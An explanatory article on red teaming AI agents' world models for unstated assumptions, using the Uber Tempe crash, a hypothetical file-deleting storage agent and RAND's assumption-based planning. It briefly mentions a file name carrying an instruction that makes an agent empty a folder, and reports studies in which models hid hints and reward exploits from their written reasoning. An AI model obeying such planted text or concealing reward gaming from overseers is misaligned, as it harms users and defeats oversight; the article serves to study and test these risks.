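# Red teaming an AI system's world model for unstated assumptions

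## Red teaming, world models and unstated assumptions

Red teaming means assigning people to challenge a plan, an organisation or a machine. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. In assumption red teaming, the testers instead look for what an AI agent or its builders took for granted about the place where the agent works, and for things in that place that the design left out. Most of the methods come from military planning and safety engineering and are older than today's AI.

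A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-documented case of such an omission. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

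The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The problem was how the software then classified her and predicted her path. It put every object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a lane was to continue along that lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still. It gave a pedestrian an explicit goal only if there was a crosswalk nearby. When an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

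The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between those two several more times, and then classified her as a bicycle. After each switch it had no history to work from. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the neighbouring lane. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software waited one second so that the operator could take over. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

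NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors, so the prediction software was not solely to blame. The software could also allow for some midblock crossings, by extrapolating a path from walking speed for anyone it steadily classed as a pedestrian. But the *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

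People at Uber knew about jaywalkers, but they had not built that knowledge into the software. The operators' training covered jaywalkers, operators had met some, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. A visit to the crash site would also have given a hint, since the median beside it had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and signs that prohibited crossing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk and to keep an object's history when its class changed. The company then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version, which had other changes too. It classed the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it.

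### What a world model is

A world model is whatever an agent uses, written out or learned, to predict the state of its environment and how that environment will respond to actions. This deliberately broad definition is based on function, like the one in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), so both a neural network and a page of rules can qualify. Narrower definitions exist, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on any of them. The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in which they can try out an action before taking it. In STPA, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, the counterpart is a controller's process model.

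Formal accounts commonly start from a loop between agent and environment. The environment is in some state *s*, which the agent cannot observe in full. The agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation *o′* with probability Ω(*o′* | *s′*). The chance of observing *o′* after doing *a* is therefore

P(*o′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ Ω(*o′* | *s′*) · T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), summed over all possible *s′*,

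and a world model is an approximation to P that the agent can consult without acting. For an agent built on a language model, the state typically enters as text in a prompt. The state may be too large to fit, and a fixed prompt can then omit evidence that bears on what happens next, according to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026). Other parts of such an agent's world model sit in its weights, its tools and the code that controls it, which makes the whole hard to inspect, as *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) notes.

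Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that world models, whether handcrafted or learned, are inevitably incomplete, and that this incompleteness leads to unexpected side effects when an agent acts. When people design the model, they judge what to leave out. According to *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they drop details that are irrelevant or only "believed to be irrelevant".

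An *unstated assumption* is something that must be true for the agent's plan to work but that nobody has written down or checked. Uber's emergency design depended on an attentive operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the driver's seat. An *unmodelled factor* is a feature of the environment that affects the outcome but is not represented in the world model, such as the intention to cross midblock, which was missing from Uber's list of goals. An *adversarial input*, which played no part in the Tempe crash, is an input chosen to make a system misbehave, such as a sticker that causes a vision system to misread a stop sign.

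### An agent that deletes unused files

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its cloud storage from filling up. The agent and the company are invented, but the job is an ordinary one. The agent's world model fits in six lines:

1. The store has a fixed capacity and holds files. Each file has a name, an owner, a size and a last-opened date.
2. A file is unused if its last-opened date is more than 180 days ago.
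3. Deleting a file moves it to a recycle bin and frees space equal to its size.
4. Anyone can restore a file from the bin for 30 days. After that the file is gone.
5. An owner who still needs a file will answer an email about it within seven days.
6. Free space is the capacity minus the total size of the files in the store.

Each night the agent lists the unused files, largest first, and emails their owners. A week later it deletes every file it has received no reply about.

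*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) illustrates its test of 205 scenarios with a very similar request, "Delete old documents to free up space". Sirdeshmukh and Wetter point out that this implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups, and that an agent that deletes the largest old files may destroy irreplaceable work. The best of the 16 models they tested met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, though stronger models have appeared since. The figure doesn't measure how often models succeed in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also made sure that an agent could discover each requirement by exploring its environment, which may not be possible in real use.

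### Two ways for the model to be wrong

Some mistakes can be fixed using concepts already in the world model. Line 4 assumes that a restore always works. But restoring a file may require free space at least equal to the file's size, and a store that needs a cleaning agent may not have that much. Free space and file size both appear in the six lines, so a programmer could use them to add the missing precondition.

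*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) treats this kind of mistake formally. Its planning models consist of a set of propositions, which are statements about the environment that can be true or false, and a set of actions. The designer may mark some of an action's preconditions and effects as possible. Each choice of which possible items are real yields one complete model, so *k* possible items yield 2ᵏ complete models, and a program can work out what a plan would do under each. Three doubts about the storage agent fit this scheme and give eight models to check: whether a restore needs free space, whether files in the bin still take up room, and whether opening a file always updates its last-opened date.

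Other mistakes involve a variable missing from the model. Suppose the company's lawyers have ordered staff to preserve certain files for a lawsuit (a legal hold). None of the six lines covers legal holds, and neither does any of the eight models, because all eight share the same set F.

*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) gives a short proof that one missing variable can lower the best result an agent can get. In the proof, the best action depends on whether a variable X is 0 or 1. An agent that observes X can pick the right action every time, but an agent without X must act the same way in both cases, so its result is an average over them.

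The storage agent is worse off than the proof requires. Suppose, for illustration, that one old file in a hundred is under a legal hold, each harmless deletion is worth 1, and losing a held file is worth −500. An agent with access to the list of holds would spare those files, delete the rest and gain an average of 0.99 per old file. An agent without the list, but with a good estimate of how common holds are and how much harm losing a held file does, would compare deleting everything (0.99 − 5 = −4.01 per file) with deleting nothing (0), and would leave the files alone. The storage agent can't make this comparison because its model doesn't include holds. It values every deletion at 1 and deletes everything, so the company loses an average of 4.01 per file.

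Real omissions do not always fit neatly into one of these two categories. Uber's software had terms for pedestrians, crosswalks and positions, so it could represent a person in the middle of the road, but its list of pedestrians' goals did not include crossing there. The distinction still matters in practice because it affects who can find the mistake. A program can go through combinations of terms that a model already contains, but to find the legal hold, someone has to talk to the legal department, or at least remember to consider it.

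### Searching a set and asking what it excludes

The same line separates the two kinds of red teaming. Let π be the agent's way of acting, let *x* be a situation that the testers can generate, and let X now be the set of all such situations. Let *u* stand for everything about the environment that the testers do not vary. During the test *u* stays at some default *u*₀, often without anyone having chosen it. Write L(π, *x*, *u*) for the harm that results. Input search looks for

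max L(π, *x*, *u*₀) over all *x* in X.

Even a perfect search of this kind covers only cases where *u* = *u*₀. Assumption red teaming looks for a component of *u*, and a plausible new value *u*₁, such that L(π, *x*, *u*₁) is large even though *x* is ordinary.

For the storage agent, X might contain files with every combination of name, owner, size, date and content. An input search could turn up something valuable, such as a file whose name contains an instruction that leads the agent to empty a whole folder. But it would miss the legal hold, because no file in the test store is under one. If the testers took their scoring rule from the same six lines, deleting a held file would count as a success.

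Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reached a related conclusion after reviewing 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods. They write that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because organisers' instructions limit which harms can be found. Instructions help determine the set X, as do the simulator and the scoring rule, though less visibly.

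Assumption red teaming has a wider reach than a search for the maximum over a known set, but its target is less well defined. Testers searching a known set can at least estimate how much of it they have covered. Challengers have no list of the things nobody thought of, so they have no coverage figure to report and no obvious point at which to stop.

### From war games to language models

Both kinds of challenge have military roots. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units to guard against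 groupthink, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans.

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, uses the term "red team" for teams that play an adversary, devil's advocates who criticise their own organisation's strategy, and panels of independent advisers. The report also describes Millennium Challenge 2002, a large military exercise. The organisers had billed the exercise as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom of action, but they controlled events so tightly that free play was impossible.

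The British military later gave the two main jobs separate names. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a red team challenges plans, ideas and assumptions, while a red cell adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or another interested party. The government still uses these terms, and the UK Resilience Academy recommends the handbook to both civilian and military readers.

Computer security adopted the practice of playing the adversary. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems, and "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had a background in the military or security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to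 that time.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, starting before anything was built and examining what the builders did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. They think part of this has been lost, because many AI companies now look for flaws in a finished model and overlook the people, tools and incentives around it. They propose adding "macro-level" red teaming across seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, while continuing "micro-level" testing of the model. At inception, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

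The history only partly supports this. In Kriegsspiel and at RAND, red was the enemy, so playing the adversary is at least as old as questioning one's own plans. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes the two as originally a single activity, in which military red teams challenged their institution's assumptions by thinking like the enemy. The stronger part of the argument does not depend on this history. A team that receives a finished model and a list of harms has little reason to ask about the legal department. But Majumdar and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether macro-level teams find more than model testers do, and they concede that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

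Searching for bad inputs is still worthwhile. Some people do attack AI systems, and an agent that reads emails and file names will eventually read text that a stranger wrote to manipulate it. A successful search also produces a specific input that causes a specific failure, which engineers can test again after a fix. Machines can run these searches in bulk. Of the 228 exercises and methods in the review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 were automated.

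Input search is also the natural next step once a challenger has named a missing factor. For example, testers can add a legal-hold flag to the test files, correct the scoring rule, and run an ordinary search to find the conditions under which the agent deletes files it should have kept. Majumdar and colleagues call the two levels complementary. Knowledge of the surrounding system helps testers decide what to test in the model, and a flaw in the model is a reason to look at the system again.

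### Four grades of evidence

The studies relevant to whether assumption red teaming works measure very different things. Their results fall into four grades, from weak to strong.

At grade one, people who use a method list more concerns than people who do not. This is easy to measure but proves little, because the longer list may contain more trivia or repeat the same worry in different words.

At grade two, the method changes how confident people are in a plan, which affects whether the plan goes ahead. But a method that makes people less confident in every plan will also stop good ones. The change is an improvement only if confidence falls more for bad plans than for good ones.

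Grade three requires a blind test. Analysts study a system with a flaw known only to the assessors, who record which analysts find it. For example, the assessors might give the analysts the storage agent's six lines and a description of the company, then see whether anyone asks about legal holds. The assessors also have to count false alarms, because an analyst who objects to everything will eventually find the flaw. It helps if the flaw comes from a real incident, because an invented flaw is one that somebody found easy to imagine.

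Grade four is evidence that projects using the method had fewer accidents or losses than similar projects that did not. This evidence is hard to collect because serious failures are rare. The stretch of road in Tempe had no pedestrian deaths or injuries in its ten-year crash history, so before the crash, a count of accidents there would have looked good whatever method a project used, even if it used none.

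Organisations often judge a red team by its influence. According to the Defense Science Board, one measure of success for the US Air Force's red team was that its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. Such a change does not show that the new plan was better than the old one. A real discovery may also have no influence. In one US missile defence programme, small groups of young officers and civil servants designed, and often built, countermeasures to the defences. Most members were recent engineering graduates with no access to classified information about the defences. Several of the countermeasures flew in actual tests. The board could not tell whether any of this had made much difference to the programme.

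## Finding out what an agent takes its environment to be

Challengers need some version of a world model before they can question it. The storage agent's six lines were easy to obtain because somebody had written them down, but nobody can directly read the part of a world model that is stored in a neural network's weights.

### Reading a planning domain

A planning-domain file is about as explicit as a world model gets. It describes the environment for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Many planners use descriptions written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which *Planning with PDDL* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) traces back to the software of Shakey, an early robot. A domain file lists predicates (properties and relations that can be true or false) and actions. An action's preconditions must be true before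 the planner can use it, and its effects are the changes it makes.

The storage agent's deletion step might look like this:

```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :precondition (and (in-store ?f) (unused ?f)
                     (owner-emailed ?f)
                     (not (owner-replied ?f)))
  :effect (and (in-bin ?f) (not (in-store ?f))))
```

In words, the agent may delete a file if the file is in the store and unused, and its owner has received an email but has not replied. Deleting the file moves it from the store to the bin.

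For each precondition, a challenger can ask what would make the agent treat it as true. Sending an email makes `owner-emailed` true, even if the owner left the company last year. The precondition that the owner has not replied is riskier, because PDDL treats anything not listed as true as false (the closed-world assumption). If the owner's reply lands in a spam folder, the planner proceeds as if there was no reply.

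The effects contain two more assumptions. The first is that this deletion always works, because standard PDDL does not allow an action to have one effect *or* another. The second is that anything the effects leave out stays the same. Helmert writes beneath a robot's move action in lecture slides on PDDL, "Everything else doesn't change." Here that means deleting a file never breaks a spreadsheet that links to it.

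To look for missing variables, the challenger compares the predicates with what people know about the company. For example, the predicates still leave out legal holds. A programmer could add an `on-hold` predicate and require it to be false. But under the closed-world assumption, any file that nobody has marked as held would then count as free to delete. The repaired action would assume that the legal department's list is complete and up to date, which also needs checking.

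A list of such assumptions could go on indefinitely, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. John McCarthy illustrated it with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other, and anyone can think of further requirements.

Close reading also finds plain mistakes. In the blocks-world example that Ewing and Greenwald give their students, a robot arm can stack a block it is holding on any block that is "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it. But a block still counts as clear after the arm picks it up, and no rule requires the two blocks to be different, so a planner could stack a block on itself. Giving the planner that goal would expose the mistake.

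Omissions also occur when software writes the domain. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns PDDL domains from demonstrations of robot tasks. In a third of its failures during online planning, the domain lacked an action or predicate that the task needed. Most of the other failures came from misidentified or misplaced objects.

Software can also repair domains, given examples of plans that work and plans that fail. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026), the best language model scored 0.87 on a measure of repair accuracy where 1 is perfect, and a conventional program scored 0.49. The language model's repaired domains passed 82% of the tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. This approach needs plans whose outcome somebody already knows, so the examples won't include a failure caused by a legal hold until the agent has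 deleted a held file or somebody has thought of the possibility.

### Simulators, tool descriptions and prompts

A simulator is a world model written as program code. Its state variables serve as predicates, and its default settings are part of the *u*₀ that input searches do not vary. Constants are also worth checking. For example, a restore function that always returns "success" encodes the assumption that restoring from the recycle bin never fails.

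Agents built on language models usually learn about their tools from written descriptions. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that leaves these descriptions largely free-form. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found thousands of descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for a parameter or did not explain what the tool returns. These faults affected which tools the models chose. A challenger can compare each description with the tool's code. Suppose the storage agent's delete tool is described as moving files to the bin, but its code skips the bin for very large files. The agent deletes the largest files first, so it would run into this exception immediately.

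Testers should examine system prompts and instruction files in the same way. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists common faults in instruction files for coding agents, such as conflicting instructions, and uses a language model to detect several of them. But these files hold only part of the agent's world model. A planner works only from its domain and problem, whereas a language model also draws on its training and may not follow every line of its prompt. Testers have to study the agent's behaviour to learn about the part that isn't in the files.

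### The street map inside a route-finding model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to give driving directions in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and computed routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The training data did not include the map. One network trained on shortest routes, one on "noisy" shortest routes (computed after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic), and one on random walks.

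All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new trips were valid, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal. The researchers could work out the current intersection from the networks' internal activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then ran two stricter tests. The first used different sequences of turns that bring a car to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, so the possible continuations are identical. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each sequence, which would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10, the noisy-route network 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50. The second test used pairs of different situations and measured the share of continuations possible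 in one but not the other that each network identified. The random-walk network identified essentially all of them, and the other two identified 20% and 24%.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain these features.

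To test whether an incoherent map affects a network's routes, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The noisy-route network's share of valid routes fell from 96% to 64% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 4% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network also had an incoherent map but still completed almost every route at 10%, so incoherence does not always lead to failure.

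Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain how a bad model can make good predictions. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Columns are rarely full, so a test of single moves hardly ever reveals this flaw. Similarly, if one old file in a hundred were under a legal hold, about 99% of the storage agent's deletions would still be correct.

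### Testing how a model extrapolates

The taxi study tested networks on the kind of task they had trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked at how a trained network handles new tasks. Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts with a world model that the testers propose, written as a function φ that assigns every input *x* to a state. The testers make up a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state, train the network briefly on it, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many such datasets. When the answers are yes or no and there are finitely many states, two scores summarise the results:

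respecting state = P(same prediction | φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*))

A network that gives every input the same answer gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, so testers need both.

In the main experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A version of the probe for continuous quantities showed that the transformer did not extrapolate from that state. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

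The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of gravity, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different nonsensical formulas, three of which did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true state.

Results from the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained on Othello games chose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. After further training to output the whole board, they often produced boards that had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Predicting the next move requires only part of the board, and the networks seem to have learned roughly that part. A model could likewise leave out a variable that seldom changes the right answer in training.

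This result is about particular networks and training methods. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier study did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into the network's design.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Vafa's networks were good at one kind of task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. It also shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

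The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other. It also requires at least two actions and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action, and some goals offer alternatives. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent, then

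|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if the agent is perfect (δ = 0) on goals of up to 51 steps and P is 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth.

The extraction works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a robot's push is to open a certain door. The tester gives the robot two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. Achieving either goal counts as success. Each goal starts with a different action, so the robot's first move shows which it has chosen. The tester repeats this for every *r* from 0 to 10. If each push has a 0.7 chance of opening the door, a perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" while *r* is 6 or less and switches to "at most *r*" at 7. The switching point gives an estimate of about 0.7.

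Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) used a different extraction method on a simulated robot arm and also found that better-performing agents had more accurate models.

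The theorem has two gaps that matter to a red team. First, it allows large relative errors for rare events. For the same perfect 51-step agent and an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound is about 0.02, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Second, the theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

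A bigger problem is that the theorem recovers the true environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds there, while a red team studies agents whose models may be wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that instead assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then extracts that model, including its errors. But testers would have to justify that assumption and know which goal the agent is pursuing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and model. For example, an agent that deletes a file under legal hold may have no representation of legal holds, or it may represent them but give them no weight.

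*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The goals still refer to the true state. If testers phrase goals in terms of what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying environment.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition, so the agent doesn't have to be competent everywhere. But the algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check the agent's model against a probability they already know, but not to discover an unknown one.

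### Asking the agent

It is much easier to ask the agent what it is assuming. A language model will readily produce a list, and reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. But it is hard to know whether this text reflects what determines the agent's actions.

Researchers have tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers in their written reasoning. They add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and look for any mention of it in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Rewarding correct answers in training increased disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward did not mention doing so either,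 even though nobody had trained them against a monitor that read their reasoning.

The overall evidence is more mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews it and concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, though far from perfect. *One Faithful Pass* also describes a study in which written steps had more influence on the answer when the problem needed more computation. That makes sense, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, while a long calculation is hard to do without notes. An unstated assumption is probably more like the hint, because the storage agent needs no extra steps to assume that nobody has placed a hold on a file.

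### What each source can show about a missing variable

A planning domain shows most clearly that a variable is missing, because anyone can check its list of predicates. But the storage agent's list also leaves out irrelevant variables, such as the weather, and nothing in the file indicates which omissions matter. Anyone can check a simulator's code too, but it has the same limitation. If a prompt or tool description doesn't mention legal holds, a challenger can't be sure that the agent doesn't know about them, because the model may have learned about them in training.

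Behavioural methods can show whether an agent responds to a variable, but the testers usually have to name the variable first. To test for legal holds with an inductive bias probe, they would have to include holds in φ. With the procedure of Richens and colleagues, they would have to include holds in the states that the goals refer to. There is a partial exception when a network keeps giving different answers for inputs that φ puts in the same state. The network may be using a variable that the testers left out, or it may just be incoherent, as the taxi networks were.

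Benchmark makers know the rules of the environment because they build it. For instance, a benchmark that Warrier and colleagues presented in 2026 tests world-model learning with queries about the environment as a whole. But *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single benchmark can test an agent's grasp of every rule, and that the choice of benchmark strongly affects which conditions get tested. An agent could do well on every benchmark and still know nothing about a particular company's legal holds.

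Of these sources, only the agent's own answers might mention legal holds before any person has thought of them. A language model has probably read about legal holds, and could well mention them if asked about the risks of deleting old files. That would be a useful lead, but it would not show that holds affect the agent's decisions. The agent might list them when asked and still delete a held file, so testers would still have to test it on one.

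## Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for identifying a plan's most important assumptions and preparing for them to fail, since every plan rests on more assumptions than anyone could check. Researchers at RAND developed it for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing. Army planners had been extrapolating current trends to a single most likely future, but by then no single future was very likely.

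*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners start with a finished plan and end with a list of things to watch for and things to do.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan. They count both apparent facts and judgements as assumptions, because some people will insist that a judgement is a fact. An AI agent also makes assumptions about the present, such as whether a file is under a legal hold, and the same steps can cover these too.

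Step two narrows the list to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change of plan. Dewar and colleagues called these assumptions "important", using the word only in this narrow sense. The assumption that the Army would have allies did not count, even though the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, because fighting one war alone would not change its plans. Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), replaced "important" with "load-bearing". A vulnerable assumption is one that a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. Planners have to set that period first, because any assumption could fail given enough time.

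Step three is to define signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is weakening or has failed. Step four is to design shaping actions, which planners take to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if they prefer that. Step five is to design hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption's failure. Dewar gives the example of driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, and joining an auto club that rescues stranded drivers is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which the assumption has failed, planning for that world, and picking out the parts of the plan that can't wait.

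If planners expect a warning before the assumption fails, they can put off any action that the warning would leave enough time for. Otherwise, they can put off only actions that would still be quick enough if started after the failure.

### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

Dewar and colleagues consider implicit assumptions the hardest to find and probably the most useful. Their main technique is to take statements about what the organisation *will* do and ask what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. Planners who write "We will stress offensive operations", for example, must expect something that favours attack, because an army could sensibly stress defence instead. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals much less, because hardly any army would set out to produce bad ones.

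When a design document states that something *must* happen, a challenger can ask who or what makes it happen. For example, if the document states that an owner must reply within seven days, somebody may enforce this rule, or the designers may have assumed a timely reply because their design depends on one.

Showing that a plan depends on an unstated assumption takes more work. Challengers collect the passages that rely on the assumption and work out how the plan would suffer if it were false. They also check whether anyone has written down what to do in that case. Interviews with the planners help, as do their speeches, earlier studies and remarks in meetings. Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the Key Assumptions Check.

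The technique needs a plan that involves real choices. The RAND team once tried it on an Army list of equipment improvements drawn up without regard to cost, and learned little because the list covered almost anything that could happen. Instructions to an AI agent can have the same problem. For example, "email the owner and wait a week" reveals much more about what its author expected to go wrong than "be careful with important files" does.

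Dewar also recommends showing the list to people who did not work on the plan, under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". This encourages them to add assumptions that seemed too obvious to include, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical ones turn up this way. Planning itself also creates new assumptions. For example, a company that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories may now depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, which its original market study had no reason to consider.

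### The Army's plans for the next 30 years

The method grew out of Army 21, a planning exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The RAND team read the Army's draft of its future doctrine and interviewed the people who wrote it. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues list nine as examples, and judge that only the implicit ones in this group were arguably load-bearing. One of those implicit assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective.

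To find events that could overturn the assumptions, the team then ran a Delphi exercise, which collects expert opinion over several rounds. Sixteen people at RAND took part, almost half of them serving officers, and 14 finished. They had to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, with ten yes-or-no questions to ask before guessing what the Army now did. Each question pointed to a change that an expert thought possible, such as the United Nations becoming strong enough to enforce sanctions by military means. Withholding news of the intervening years was meant to stop the experts from extrapolating current events.

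The team matched these questions with the assumptions and took four pairs to a three-day workshop, where each pair became a future world. In one of them, other countries had learned to defeat American long-range weapons. Signposts for this were fairly easy to define, because armies demonstrate new technology some time before they deploy it. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research to stay ahead. In another world, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main peacekeeper. The participants could not think of any single event that would prove this was happening, and one UN intervention would not be enough.

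Dewar later wrote that finding the weapons assumption led to changes in the doctrine, which then stressed the importance of keeping the lead. The United States did keep it, so the case doesn't show how well the Army would have coped if the assumption had failed.

### The five steps applied to the storage agent

One of the storage agent's rules is to delete every file it has received no reply about. This is right only if an owner's silence means that nobody needs the file, which involves two assumptions. The first, that an owner who needs a file will answer in time, is line 5 of the world model. The second, that nobody except the owner has a claim on the file, is missing from the model's six lines. A challenger who asks who else might have a claim will probably think of colleagues and auditors, and may think of lawyers.

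| Step | Owners who need a file answer within seven days | No file that the agent deletes is under a legal hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Explicit, in line 5 | Implicit in the rule that silence permits deletion |
| 2. Load-bearing and vulnerable? | Yes. Without it, silence means nothing, and people go on holiday or leave the company | Yes. Without it, the agent needs a new check, and somebody could sue the company this year |
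| 3. Signpost | More emails bounce or receive automatic replies | The legal department opens a case |
| 4. Shaping action | Send reminders, and assign new owners to the files of people who leave | Have the legal department move held files out of the store |
| 5. Hedging action | Keep deleted files for 90 days instead of 30 | Set up a way to pause all deletions at once |

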